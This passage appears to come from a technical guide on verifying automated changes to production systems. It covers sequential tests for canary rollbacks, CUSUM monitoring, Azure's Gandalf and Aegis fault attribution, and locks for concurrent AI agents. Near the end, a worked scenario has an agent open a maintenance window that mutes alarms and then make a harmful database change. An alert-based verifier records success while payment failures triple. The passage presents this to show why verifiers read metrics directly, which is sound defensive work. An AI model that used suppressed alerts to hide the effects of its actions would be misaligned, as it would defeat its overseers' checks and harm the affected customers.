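where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 17 of the first 20 failures come from the canary, the ratio is about 44, which isn't enough for a rollback at the 1% level. With 18 of 20 it would be about 263, which is enough. The inverse of the highest ratio so far is a sequential p-value, which operators can check at any time. For 17 of 20 it is 2.3% if the ratio was never higher before. A test planned for exactly 20 failures would give 0.26%, so the freedom to look at any time makes the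 same evidence count for noticeably less.

The same reasoning produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. The interval at each moment contains every value the sequential test has not yet rejected. For the difference between two failure rates, the simplest way to build one is to replace the 1.96 in the ordinary 95% interval with a larger number. A common mixture method, tuned for 20,000 requests per group, uses about 3.0 at that size, 3.8 at 2,000 and 3.3 at 200,000.

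In the earlier example, each group had 20,000 requests and the margin was 0.5 points. When 200 requests failed without the new setting and 210 failed with it, the ordinary interval for the difference was −0.15 to +0.25 points. The wider interval, which allows the operators to check the results as often as they like, is −0.26 to +0.36, so they can still keep the setting. If 400 requests had failed with the setting instead of 210, the wider interval would be +0.63 to +1.37, and they could still undo it.

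Many commercial testing platforms offer Bayesian analysis, which reports figures such as a 95% probability that the new version is worse. Vendors often claim that this makes repeated checking harmless. In September 2026 Spotify pointed out that the usual Bayesian analysis initially treats all possible effects as equally plausible, and that stopping when such a probability crosses a threshold produces as many false positives as peeking at an ordinary test. A Bayesian method that stops on the likelihood ratio does control false positives, but it is the same as the mixture test.

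### A few planned looks

A group-sequential design allows a limited number of looks at the data and divides the permitted error rate among them. Before the test, the operators estimate the largest sample it will reach and choose a spending function, which sets how much of the error rate they may use by each point in the test. With a quadratic function and a 5% limit, they may use 0.3% by the time a quarter of the data is in, 1.25% by halfway, 2.8% by three-quarters and the full 5% at the end. An early rollback therefore needs very strong evidence, but the last look is almost as sensitive as an ordinary test. The number and timing of the looks can change during the test, as long as the results so far don't influence them.

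Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compared the methods in simulations with 500 observations per group and a one-sided 5% test. The table gives the chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The group-sequential figures are for quadratic spending and a correctly estimated sample size.

| Method | 14 looks | 56 looks | After every observation |
|---|---|---|---|
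| Group-sequential | 90% | 89% | Not practical |
| Mixture test | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Ordinary test with Bonferroni correction | 75% | 62% | 40% |

A single test at the end would detect the difference about 94% of the time. The group-sequential design would detect it almost as often, but the mixture test would detect it much less often because it also allows for looks that never take place. Spotify's *Experimentation RFP*, a buyer's guide from the company's own testing product, puts the extra data needed at a few percent for a group-sequential design and as much as 50% for tests that allow unlimited looks.

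However, the group-sequential design depends on estimating the sample size in advance. When the simulated experiments ran well past the planned size, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 7% or 8%. Traffic to a canary can be hard to predict during an incident, and the mixture test's guarantee doesn't depend on predicting it.

For an agent that checks only after 1, 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, the Bonferroni correction may well be good enough. It means running each of the five tests at the 1% level, which is easy to explain to an engineer whose release the agent has rolled back. If data arrives continuously and the main concern is a severe fault, Spotify recommends a test that allows any number of checks. Such a test is less sensitive, but this matters less when the fault is severe and therefore easy to detect.

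### Netflix's tests of whole distributions

Netflix pays close attention to play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of the title. The average is a poor summary of play delay, partly because an extra second matters more to someone who already waits a long time on a slow connection than to someone whose titles start almost immediately.

Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of waits in the two groups. For each group and every possible wait x, they calculate the share of titles that start within x. The new version is at least as good if its share is at least as high as the old version's for every x, a condition called stochastic ordering. That conclusion holds under any scoring that prefers shorter waits, so developers don't have to agree on how much worse one ten-second wait is than two five-second waits.

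Suppose 90% of titles start within two seconds on the old version and 92% on the new one, but the share that start within five seconds falls from 99% to 97%. The condition fails at five seconds, so the new version counts as a regression even though most viewers wait less. A developer might reasonably release it anyway, so a person should review this kind of result.

The program doesn't know the true shares, so it draws a band around each group's observed curve. For a single look at n observations, the band extends above and below the curve by

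√[ln(2/α) / (2n)]

For unlimited looks, Netflix uses a formula from Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*:

0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

where e is about 2.718. With 10,000 observations and α at 5%, the first band extends 0.014 (1.4 percentage points) in each direction and the second 0.028, about twice as far. To make the second band as narrow as the first, the operators would need about 42,000 observations. The ratio hardly changes as the data grows, and at a million observations it is still only about 2.1.

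The program rejects the new version as soon as the band for its share lies entirely below the old version's band at any wait x. For metrics where any change would be suspicious, the program rejects the new version if the bands separate in either direction.

With that rule alone, testing a good release would never end, because the test can reject the new version but never accept it. Netflix therefore added a rule that accepts the new version once the bands rule out, at every x, any shortfall larger than a tolerance the developer chooses. The tolerance works like a margin applied to the whole curve. If the observations are independent, the chance of a wrong verdict from either rule is at most α.

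The second rule also limits how long the test can last. With α at 1% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the program needs at most about 58,000 titles per group. A tolerance of 2 points raises that to about 370,000.

In one canary test, a change to Netflix's application made titles start more slowly. The sequential p-value fell below 1% after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the bands showed that the median wait had increased by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, so the developers knew there was a slowdown but not its exact size. They could have continued the test to get a more precise figure without weakening the guarantee.

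Play delay is measured only for titles that start, so it can miss a fault that stops them from starting. Netflix therefore also monitors how often titles start successfully in each group, by comparing the distributions of the gaps between successful starts. In another canary, a bug prevented playback on several types of device. The gaps grew longer, and the p-value fell below 1% after 11 seconds.

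Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier approach, which used ordinary tests, would have taken 30 minutes or longer in both cases. The new test saves time because it allows action on the early data, not because it is more sensitive. An ordinary test on the same 11 seconds of data would have needed a smaller difference. The new test is also cautious. In the simulation where the ordinary tests raised 57 and 64 false alarms, it raised none, although its setting permitted about five. We can't tell from two successful cases how often this caution makes it miss a small regression.

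### What the guarantees depend on

Wald's test assumes that requests fail independently of one another. If a single network timeout causes nine requests to fail at once, the total jumps by 6.2 and the program immediately undoes the change. Counting affected users or separate bursts instead of requests would help. The correction for correlation between successive readings in a canary comparison shows how large the problem can be, but it doesn't restore the guarantee for continuous checking.

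The problem also occurs when a program measures the same users repeatedly. A user who listened to a lot of music yesterday will probably do so today, and each day's listening changes that user's total. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports that standard sequential tests can then produce too many false positives, even though they are designed for repeated looks at the data. A/A tests that include the stopping rule would show how often these false positives occur.

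Netflix's comparison of the gaps between events assumes that events keep arriving at the same average rate. That is reasonable for a test that lasts 11 seconds, but not for one that runs all day on a rarely used device. Looking only at which group each new event comes from avoids this assumption. Wald described a similar case, in which two guns fire at a target at the same moment in gusty wind. The wind changes from shot to shot but affects both guns equally, so the one with more hits is probably more accurate. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* reports that such a comparison at Netflix took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices.

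Lindon and Kallus (2024) developed further tests for events whose rate varies over time in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*. They applied these tests to customer support calls, so that Netflix can end an experiment as soon as the new version clearly leads to more calls. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* presents a later version of this work.

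These methods cancel out changes that affect both groups equally. They don't help if the effect of the intervention changes, for example if a new setting works well only until the lunchtime peak. A retrained machine-learning model may even have learned from the disturbance it was supposed to correct. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) therefore treats the length of the comparison and the rollback margin as settings to test by experiment rather than as fixed rules.

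Suppose 0.01% of requests normally fail, and the canary and the control each receive 10 requests a second. A version of Wald's test that looks only at which group each failure comes from needs about 74 failures on average to detect a doubling of the canary's failure rate, which takes nearly seven hours. Checking the results more often can't shorten this, because failures are so rare.

If no data arrives, the total stays at zero and the program keeps watching. Some systems promote the update instead. The software for *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a canary design for robots and other physical agents, includes a test that requires a canary to be promoted if it receives no traffic during its observation window. This may prevent updates from getting stuck, but it treats a lack of data as evidence that the update is safe.

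Successes are often recorded sooner than failures, which can mislead a test that runs while data is still arriving. Suppose a change causes 20% of requests to hang, and the system records them as failures only after 60 seconds. At 10 requests a second, the system records eight successes every second and no failures at first. Wald's test reaches its limit of 295 successes in a row after 37 seconds, so the program keeps the change, and the first failures appear 23 seconds later.

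A simple solution is to group requests by start time and count each one only after the time limit has passed, whether or not it succeeded. This delays every verdict by a minute. A program can avoid most of that delay for rollbacks by acting on recorded failures immediately and waiting only before it keeps a change.

### How long to keep watching

At 10 requests a second, Wald's test typically takes about a minute and a half to clear a harmless change. This result shows only that the failure rate was acceptable during that time. A memory leak would barely have started, and a change made on Sunday night would not yet have been exposed to Monday's traffic.

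KL and colleagues describe the same problem at Meta, where some regressions become visible only after hours of accumulated traffic. Other deployments are waiting in the queue and the engineer wants to move on, so Meta watches each stage for a preset period. Azure's Gandalf system uses short and long observation windows together.

The minimum time to watch a change before expanding its rollout depends on how the change could fail. A new cache setting needs at least enough time for the cache to fill, and a database change should run through a daily peak. If nine out of ten past harmful changes of a certain kind showed up within four hours, stopping after ten minutes is hard to justify. But waiting a whole day before every expansion would delay many good changes to catch a few bad ones. It is usually better to expand the rollout once the early evidence is good and keep monitoring, with the old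 version ready to restore.

Continuing Wald's original total after the change has passed makes later faults slow to detect. If the service runs normally for a day at 100 requests a second, the total falls to about −27,000. A fault that then doubles the failure rate would have to last most of another day before the total reached the upper limit.

CUSUM monitoring, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

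new total = max(0, old total + score)

The scores can be the same as before, 0.693 for a failure and −0.0102 for a success. Past good results no longer count in the change's favor, so the monitoring responds quickly no matter when the harm begins.

The alarm limit must be higher than 4.55 because monitoring never ends, and any limit will eventually produce a false alarm. If failures are independent and the normal rate stays at 1%, the average number of requests between false alarms is at least e^h, where h is the limit. At 100 requests a second, a limit of 19.4 keeps false alarms to about one a month or fewer on average. Detecting a doubled failure rate then takes about 5,000 requests, or 50 seconds. These scores would usually miss a rise to 1.3%, but a second total with scores designed for that rate would detect it in about eight minutes.

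CUSUM also works for other metrics. Suppose a service has an average latency of 100 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10 and one independent reading a minute. To look for an increase of 10 milliseconds, the program can subtract 105 from each reading, add the result to the total and raise an alarm when the total reaches 50. It will usually detect the increase after about 10 minutes. An alarm triggered by any single reading above 130 would take about 44 minutes and raise slightly more false alarms.

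A real service's normal failure rate rises and falls during the day, so an ordinary busy morning could set off a CUSUM alarm. Leaving a few servers on the old version for a day or two as a control group lets the program monitor the difference between the groups instead. Where that isn't possible, the program can subtract a forecast of the failure rate for that time of day, although forecast errors will also accumulate in the total.

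When an alarm goes off, the last time the total was zero is an estimate of when the harm began. This can be much earlier than the alarm if the harm is small. Engineers can look for changes made shortly before that time, but a slow fault such as a memory leak may have started many hours earlier.

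## Separating the action from other changes made at the same time

Knowing roughly when harm began is only a start, because on a busy system several changes will have happened around that time. Suppose unrelated changes arrive at random at an average of 12 an hour. A ten-minute period then contains two on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − e⁻² = 86%

So 86% of faults not caused by any change will still have a change in the ten minutes before them. If engineers start with a 50% chance that a change caused the fault, finding a change in those ten minutes should raise that to only about 54%, even if harmful changes always show their effects within ten minutes.

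Timing is much better evidence when few changes could be responsible. If only one change a day reaches the failing machine, the chance that it falls in the ten minutes before the failure by coincidence is about 0.7%. Finding a change in that window would then raise the probability that it caused the failure from 50% to over 99%.

*Aegis*, by Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, describes a system for tracing faults to changes in Azure and reports that "there is almost always some change right before a fault spike". When Li and colleagues described Gandalf, about 45% of Azure's clusters received several deployments a day. *AIOps Unleashed*, a Microsoft keynote (Xu, 2025), puts the number of updates across Azure at more than 15,000 a day, though this may include smaller changes than the 300 or so daily deployments in the Gandalf paper.

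AI agents that diagnose faults can easily give timing too much weight. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) includes instructions that tell one such agent to rank changes made within minutes before an alert as the most likely causes. The instructions also require a causal path from the change to the failing application, such as a dependency. Without that second rule, the agent would suspect a recent change in nearly every fault on a busy system.

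The cause may also be a change to a different service. In another of Meta's replay experiments, a changed ranking service sent requests that exposed a hidden defect in a service it depended on. Nadgowda and colleagues report that automatic monitoring quickly detected the failures, but the pattern of restarts showed only which service was failing. Engineers first had to work out which experiment was sending the requests.

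### How Gandalf assigns blame

Gandalf looks for a pattern across many machines. Azure installs a new version of a component on different machines at different times, so if the new version causes a fault, the fault should appear on one machine after another as they get the new version.

Gandalf first sorts error messages into fault types, because one error code can cover several unrelated problems. For each type, it forecasts the normal number of faults per hour from the past 30 days, using the Holt-Winters method, which combines a metric's recent level, trend and repeating cycle. It treats a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast as an anomaly. If forecast errors followed a bell curve, a count that far off would occur by chance about once in 16,000 readings. But Gandalf tracks more than 2,000 fault types, so hourly readings would still produce about three false anomalies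 a day.

Next, Gandalf looks at each machine that had the fault. It counts a vote for blaming every component deployed there before the fault, and a veto for every component deployed there afterwards, because a later deployment can't have caused it. It then adds up the votes and vetoes from all machines and calculates a score for each component:

score = Σ wᵢ × ln[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

P₁ is the number of votes from faults within 1 hour of the deployment, P₂ within 24 hours and P₃ within 72 hours, while P₄ includes all later faults. The weights w₁ to w₄ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so early faults count most. B is the number of vetoes from faults in the 72 hours before the deployment. A time window contributes to the score only if it has more votes than vetoes.

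Suppose four machines have the same fault on the same day, and each has received two updates:

| Machine | Firewall updated | Disk driver updated | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | 10:00 | 10:20 |
| 2 | 11:00 | 9:30 | 9:50 |
| 3 | 8:00 | 12:00 | 12:30 |
| 4 | 11:30 | 13:00 | 13:40 |

Judging from machine 1 alone, either update could have caused the problem. Across all four machines, the disk driver update has four votes within an hour and no vetoes, so its score is 15 × ln 5, or 24.1. The firewall update has three votes, none within an hour, and a veto from machine 2, so its score is 7 × ln 1.5, or 2.8.

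Gandalf then checks how much of the fault the suspected rollout could explain. It divides the number of machines that had the fault during that rollout by the total number that had it, and drops the rollout as a suspected cause if the ratio is below 0.8. If the fault appeared only on these four machines, the ratio for the disk driver is 1. If six machines without the new driver also had it, the ratio is 0.4, and something other than the driver probably caused the fault.

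Gandalf attributes the fault to the remaining component with the highest score, after reducing the scores of older rollouts. Suppose developers fix a release that caused time-outs. If time-outs return a few weeks later, a newer release is more likely to be responsible, but the old one still has all its votes. Gandalf therefore multiplies each score by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0.2 as the rollout gets older, over a monitoring period of up to 90 days.

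A rollout may not be worth stopping even when it clearly caused a fault. In the last step, a classifier stops the rollout or lets it continue, based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects. Li and colleagues trained the classifier on past deployments, with feedback from the teams responsible.

Under this formula, a window adds to the score only if it has more than twice as many votes as vetoes. If a fault hit 100 machines in the three days before a release and 150 in the three days after, the 72-hour window would lower the score, even though the fault had become 50% more common. This protects harmless releases from blame for background faults, but it could also hide a moderate increase in a common fault.

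### One hour and thirty days

Gandalf runs two analyses side by side. The fast one compares the hour before each deployment with the hour after it, and produces a decision in about five minutes. Most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour of deployment. The slow one covers 30 days, takes about three hours, and can stop a rollout that passed the fast one.

Only Gandalf's slow analysis could have found the gradual fault that appeared more than 32 hours after a deployment. It also caught an update to Azure's network software that made operating systems crash one to three days later. The update had skipped one hardware version, which left old firmware running with a new driver. Gandalf identified the right update, although many others were in progress on the same clusters.

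A long delay between a faulty change and the failure it causes can also make a harmless change look responsible. In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer's operating-system update later tried to use it. Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update. Giving more weight to recent changes makes this mistake more likely.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of Gandalf's method on real rollouts from 2018. They measured precision, the share of stopped rollouts that were actually bad, and recall, the share of bad rollouts that Gandalf stopped. Adding the check on where the fault appeared raised precision by 77%. Removing the gradual reduction of old blame lowered precision by 58.8% and recall by 12.7%. Removing the vetoes lowered precision by only 8.7% and left recall unchanged. Removing the time weights also lowered only precision. The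 window lengths made little difference unless the first two windows were too long.

### How accurate Gandalf was

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. The 100% recall means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so it doesn't count smaller harm that Gandalf missed.

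The second set of results covers the control plane, the services that create, change and delete customers' resources. Gandalf made more than 1,200 decisions there and filed 39 incidents. Two were false alarms, so precision was 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. Gandalf missed 2 real faults.

The reported recall of 99.8% doesn't fit the usual definition. Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 bad rollouts, so its recall was also 94.9%. The higher figure matches the share of all decisions that were not misses, (1,200 − 2)/1,200. Like overall accuracy, this share is misleading when harm is rare, because a program that never stopped a rollout would still score 96.8%.

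The false acceptance rate was therefore about 5%, and the false rollback rate, counting each stopped rollout as a rollback, was about 0.2%. Both are good results, but with only 39 bad rollouts, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate runs from below 1% to about 17%. The calculation also assumes somebody eventually noticed every fault Gandalf missed. One of the two known misses was due to incomplete logs. In the other, the faulty component reported only general time-outs, which misled Gandalf about the cause.

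### Aegis and the problem of few units

Gandalf's method works best when a release reaches thousands of machines at different times. A release of a control-plane service usually reaches a whole region, zone or cluster at once. When Yan and colleagues described Aegis, Azure had millions of machines but only a couple of thousand clusters and around 50 public regions, with three zones each. If a service is deployed by region, there are therefore very few chances to see whether a fault follows the change.

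Aegis scores each fault spike by how far it rises above the average for the 21 days before the change, measured in standard deviations, and lowers the score the longer after the change the spike occurs. Suppose a region normally has 20 failures an hour, with a standard deviation of 5. Three hours after a deployment, it has 50. The increase is six standard deviations, and in the settings that Yan and colleagues tested, the three-hour delay reduces the score by a third, to 4.

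Aegis then compares the spike with the same type of fault in other regions during the surrounding two weeks. If 50 failures is higher than 98% of those readings, the score stays at about 3.9. If failures have risen everywhere and 50 is higher than only 40% of the readings, the score falls to 1.6. The other regions are used much as they are in difference-in-differences. But with raw counts, a large region could rank high on an ordinary day, so failure rates are safer.

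The last factor is engineers' knowledge of the system. For a networking error, Aegis multiplies a networking component's score by ten and divides an irrelevant component's score by 100, so the 3.9 becomes 39 or 0.04. Aegis then adds up the scores for all faults and compares the results for each software build across the places that received it. A defect may appear only under certain settings, so a few very high scores can be enough to flag a build. Finally, Aegis discards suspicions that a planned disaster drill or the record of calls between services can explain.

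On more than 700 deployments from early 2022, Aegis achieved about 80% precision and 80% recall. Removing the engineers' weights cut precision by 37.5% and nearly halved recall. The bad releases Aegis missed caused failures in a metric the experiment didn't include. Aegis's precision and recall are lower than Gandalf's, but Yan and colleagues did not compare the systems directly because they cover different changes and faults.

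### Estimating harm that has not happened yet

Aegis also estimates how much harm a stopped change would have done in the regions it had not reached. Simply multiplying failure rates could give results above 100%, so Aegis works with the logarithm of the odds:

X = ln[r / (1 − r)]

where r is the failure rate. It measures how much X rose where the change was deployed, adds the same amount to X in each remaining region, and converts the result back to a failure rate.

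If failures rose from 0.1% to 1% of requests in the first region, the log-odds of failure rose by 2.31. The same increase would be expected to raise the failure rate from 0.2% to about 2% in a second region, and from 20% to about 72% in a region already failing because of another incident. Multiplying that last region's rate by ten would instead give an impossible 200%.

In January 2022, a networking release went out with a missing file, and failures when creating groups of virtual machines rose 148-fold. Aegis projected a 158- to 169-fold increase in the remaining regions, with 95% confidence. That range is probably too narrow, because its limits come from differences between places that already have the change, and Aegis detected the problem in a canary region before the release had spread widely. The method also assumes that the release caused the whole increase and that other regions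 would react the same way. Nobody could check the projection because the team rolled the release back.

### What Azure uses now

Microsoft later reported that Gandalf had become the default check for releases in many Azure services. Its newer, broader system, Brain, combines health metrics, past incidents and a live map of dependencies. According to Microsoft's *Meet Brain* (2026), Brain also tracks the rollouts and planned operations in progress. When errors rise in one service, Brain can connect them to a rollout in another and have the deployment system pause that rollout. Microsoft reports that precision has "improved significantly" but gives no figure to compare with those for Gandalf and Aegis.

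Meta is exploring distributed tracing, which follows individual requests from service to service. KL and colleagues expect this to show causes that combined metrics can't. *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that explains its reasoning as it looks for the responsible change. It reports better results than earlier methods on three industrial datasets.

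### Recording every change, including those by agents

None of these systems can attribute a problem to a change it has no record of. In April 2022, Aegis attributed a rise in failed virtual-machine operations to a component called AzSM. The defect was in AzCPGateway, a gateway that AzSM's requests passed through, but Aegis had no data on the gateway's deployments. The alert was still useful, because the AzSM team investigated and found the real cause.

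An AI agent that changes a setting directly can easily create the same gap, since deployment records usually cover only official releases. The change log should therefore include every restart and every change to a setting or index, whether it came from an agent, a person or a scheduled job. Each entry needs the exact start and end time, the machines affected, the previous value and any later rollback. The log should also include failed attempts, because a command that returns an error may already have changed something.

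Writing a log entry takes a fraction of a second, so keeping a log causes almost no delay. The log gives engineers and programs a complete list of changes that might have moved a metric, though it does not prevent changes from overlapping.

### Locks

A lock prevents overlapping changes by letting only one agent change a service at a time. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without one. In its test, a faulty rollout had left several services running the wrong software image, the package each service starts from. One AI agent had to repair them while another prepared a canary by copying one service's current image.

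The first agent listed the affected services before the canary existed. The second agent copied the bad image to the canary before the first had replaced that image. Both reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Because the canary had no running copies, it would have raised no alarm until a later release sent it live traffic. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have had the right image.

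Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of conflicting tasks ten times each. Without coordination, the agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as agents working in turn, but only 13% of the runs ended correctly. Locks prevented most of the errors but removed nearly all of the time savings, leaving the agents only 1.04 times as fast as agents working in turn. Runs with locks averaged 0.81 deadlocks, in which each agent waited for something the other had locked, and one agent had to undo its work and start again.

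Databases can use locks because their operations usually finish within milliseconds, but an AI agent may think for minutes. *Position* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the usual alternative, letting agents work at the same time and restarting one if they conflict, wastes expensive computation. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, restarting was slower than having the agents take turns.

The CoAgent system notifies an agent when another agent changes something the first one has read. The notified agent then decides whether its plan is still valid and repairs only the affected steps. With this method, the agents worked 1.4 times as fast as they did one at a time, but about 5% of the runs went wrong because an agent misjudged a notification.

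CoAgent leaves the system in a consistent state, but it does not make the metrics easier to interpret, because both changes still happen at about the same time. To help with attribution, a lock has to last until the observation window ends. If an action takes 2 minutes and the window lasts 30, a service can receive at most 45 changes a day, compared with the 288 it would need at 12 changes an hour. Locking only the affected service and its closest dependencies reduces the delay. An urgent repair should be able to override the lock, and the override should be logged.

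### Spacing and staggering

A fixed gap between changes to the same service works much like a lock. With a one-hour gap, the service can receive up to 24 changes a day, and a fault that appears within the hour can be traced to the change that caused it. A fault that takes 32 hours to appear would require a gap of at least 32 hours, which allows less than one change a day. Gaps are therefore mainly useful for faults that appear quickly.

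Companies also leave gaps between the stages of a single rollout. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* says that one purpose of gradual deployment is to detect a change's unexpected effects "in relative isolation". Yan and colleagues describe an urgent fix that Azure deployed to 46 regions in five batches, with 6 to 8 hours between batches, so the waiting alone took 24 to 32 hours.

But slower rollouts also overlap with more other rollouts. More than 20% of the rollouts in Li and colleagues' data lasted over 1,000 minutes. At 300 rollouts a day, these alone would put at least 40 in progress at any moment. False alarms increase the overlap because each one holds up the queue and, as KL and colleagues point out, leaves more changes partly deployed. Azure's canary environments, where operators most want to catch a bad change, had more than twice as many simultaneous deployments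 as production.

Applying two changes in a different order on different machines can separate their effects without delaying either change until the other is finished everywhere. In the four-machine example, the firewall update came first on three machines and the disk driver update came first on one. If both updates had arrived within minutes of each other on every machine, and the fault had followed half an hour later, the two updates would have had identical scores.

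Suppose an agent makes change A at 9:00 and change B at 13:00 in region 1, and makes them in the opposite order at the same times in region 2. If failures rise at 9:00 in region 1 and at 13:00 in region 2, A is the likely cause. If they rise at 13:00 in both regions, the two changes may be harmful only in combination, although something else could have gone wrong at 13:00. More regions with different start times would help distinguish these explanations.

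Here, staggering delays each change by four hours in one of the two regions. It works only if the changes can be made in either order, so it can't be used when change B needs change A to run.

### When two agents have to act together

When neither change can wait, a factorial design assigns each one at random and independently of the other, so some servers get neither, some get one and some get both.

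Suppose each server has 16 gigabytes of memory and normally uses 10. One agent wants to enlarge the cache, which takes another 4 gigabytes. Another agent wants to add worker processes, which also take 4. Either change fits, but together they need 18 gigabytes, so the operating system starts killing processes. The failure rates might be:

| | Normal cache | Larger cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal workers** | 1.0% | 0.9% |
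| **More workers** | 0.9% | 3.0% |

Each change alone reduces failures by 0.1 percentage points, but both together raise them by 2 points. The interaction is the effect of the larger cache with more workers, minus its effect with the normal number:

(3.0 − 0.9) − (0.9 − 1.0) = 2.2 percentage points

With 5,000 requests in each group, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 1.5 to 2.9 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The operators can undo whichever change is less useful and keep the other.

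Two agents that tested their changes separately would probably undo both, and neither would discover that its change was harmless without the other. Servers with the larger cache fail 1.95% of requests on average and the others 0.95%, so the cache seems to add one percentage point. The extra workers seem to add the same amount.

In Azure's South France region, Gandalf stopped a release of the service that manages disks. The defect was in another component, but it appeared only when that component ran alongside the new release. Stopping the release was right, and only three customer subscriptions were affected, but the other component's team had to make the permanent fix. Li and colleagues point out that the change Gandalf identifies may trigger a fault without being its root cause.

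A factorial test measures the average effect of each change as precisely as a separate test with the same total traffic, because all four groups contribute to both comparisons. The standard error of an interaction is about twice that of an average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size as an average effect takes four times as many requests. At 10 requests a second per group, collecting 5,000 requests in each group takes just over 8 minutes. Each group would need about 78,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 points, which would take more than two hours.

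Testing every combination of changes leaves many servers without a change that may be helping until the test ends, so the method is poorly suited to an outage. The number of groups also doubles with each added change, so ten changes require 1,024 groups, most of which would get too little traffic to judge. Operators can still estimate the average effect of each change and reserve the full comparison for pairs that are likely to conflict, such as two changes that use the same memory.

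### Undoing several suspects during an outage

If a serious fault has already started and any of six recent changes could be responsible, restoring service matters more than finding out which one caused it. Suppose exactly one change is the cause, each is equally likely, and a rollback takes ten minutes, including the check. Undoing the changes one at a time takes 35 minutes on average. Undoing all six at once takes ten minutes but also removes five harmless changes. A compromise is to undo three, then the other three if the fault continues. This takes 15 minutes on average and leaves three harmless changes in place half the time.

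Afterwards, engineers can restore the changes one at a time and watch for the fault to return. If the fault occurs only when two of the changes are present together, whichever of the two they restore second will look like the only cause.

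## Reading the metrics that alert suppression hides

An engineer who restores suspected changes one at a time has to notice if the fault returns. There may be no alert when it does, because operators often suppress alerts during planned work to avoid waking people for no reason. A program that verifies an agent's actions by waiting for alerts can therefore miss serious harm.

### From a reading to a notification

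Suppose the share of failed payments on a service jumps to 6%. A collection program stores the reading. An alert rule queries the stored readings, perhaps once a minute, and compares the result with a threshold. If the result stays above the threshold for long enough, the rule raises an alert. Other software then either suppresses the alert or passes it on to notify an engineer or start an automatic response.

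Alert suppression can act at almost any point in this chain. An exclusion inside a rule removes certain readings before the comparison, so the rule never creates an alert for them. Disabling the whole rule also prevents the alert. The metric's definition can contain an exclusion too, as when Azure's monitoring counted every HTTP 400 response as a customer's mistake.

Alertmanager handles alerts raised by rules in Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system. The Prometheus page *Alertmanager* describes several ways to reduce notifications. Grouping combines similar alerts, so hundreds of servers that can't reach their database produce one message. Inhibition holds back some alerts while a more important one is active, such as alerts about individual parts of a cluster when the whole cluster is unreachable. A silence stops notifications for matching alerts for a set time. Operators can also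 limit the number of active alerts with the same name, and Alertmanager drops new ones above that limit. According to AWS's *Silencing alert notifications for Prometheus data sources*, a silence stops only the notifications, and Prometheus continues to evaluate the rules.

CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, marks each alarm as OK, ALARM or INSUFFICIENT_DATA. Since February 2026, users have been able to mute alarms for a set period. According to AWS's *Alarm Mute Rules*, CloudWatch still evaluates a muted alarm and records its changes of state, but doesn't carry out its actions. Those actions can include adding servers as well as sending messages, so muting an alarm can make an overload worse.

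When the mute period ends, CloudWatch runs the muted actions if the alarm is still in the same state. If the alarm has returned to OK, the muted ALARM action never runs, according to AWS's *How alarm mute rules work*. Azure Monitor, Microsoft's equivalent, keeps suppressed alerts in its list, but Microsoft's *Alert processing rules* says they never trigger their actions, even if the problem continues after the maintenance window.

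| Kind of suppression | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in a rule, or a disabled rule | The alert | Collection of the metric |
| Alertmanager grouping | Separate notifications | Rule evaluation and one combined notification |
| Alertmanager inhibition | Notifications for related alerts | Rule evaluation and the main notification |
| Alertmanager silence | Matching notifications | Rule evaluation |
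| CloudWatch mute rule | Notifications and automatic actions, until the rule ends | Evaluation and changes of state |
| Azure suppression rule | Notifications and automatic actions, permanently | Evaluation and the list of alerts |

None of these stops the collection of the metric, so a verifier that reads the metric directly can still see the harm.

### A harmful action without a new alert

Suppose a service handles 1,000 payments a minute, of which 0.5% normally fail, and an alarm goes off when more than 1% fail. The alarms follow CloudWatch's rules.

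| Time | Event | Payments failing | New notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A fault occurs and the failure alarm goes off | 2% | Yes |
| 10:05 | The agent opens a 30-minute maintenance window | 2% | No |
| 10:06 | The agent changes a database setting | 2% | No |
| 10:08 | The new setting triples the failures | 6% | No, because the failure alarm is already on |
| 10:10 | The latency alarm goes off | 6% | No, because the window mutes it |
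| 10:20 | The verifier finds no new alerts and records success | 6% | No |
| 10:35 | The window ends | 6% | Yes, for latency |

The failure alarm would have stayed quiet even without the maintenance window, whether 2% or 6% of payments were failing. According to AWS, a CloudWatch alarm carries out its actions only when its state changes, except for actions that add or remove servers. A system that groups alerts could similarly keep the latency alert quiet by adding it to the open incident.

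By 10:35, the setting has caused about 1,080 additional failed payments. In Azure, the muted latency alert still would not have notified anyone. Microsoft also warns that a new or changed suppression rule can take up to 30 minutes to take effect, so the start and end of the quiet period can be hard to predict.

A verifier that queried the failure rate itself would have detected the harm almost immediately. In the first minute after 10:08, about 60 payments failed, compared with about 20 in a typical minute before the change. If payments fail independently, the difference is more than four standard errors.

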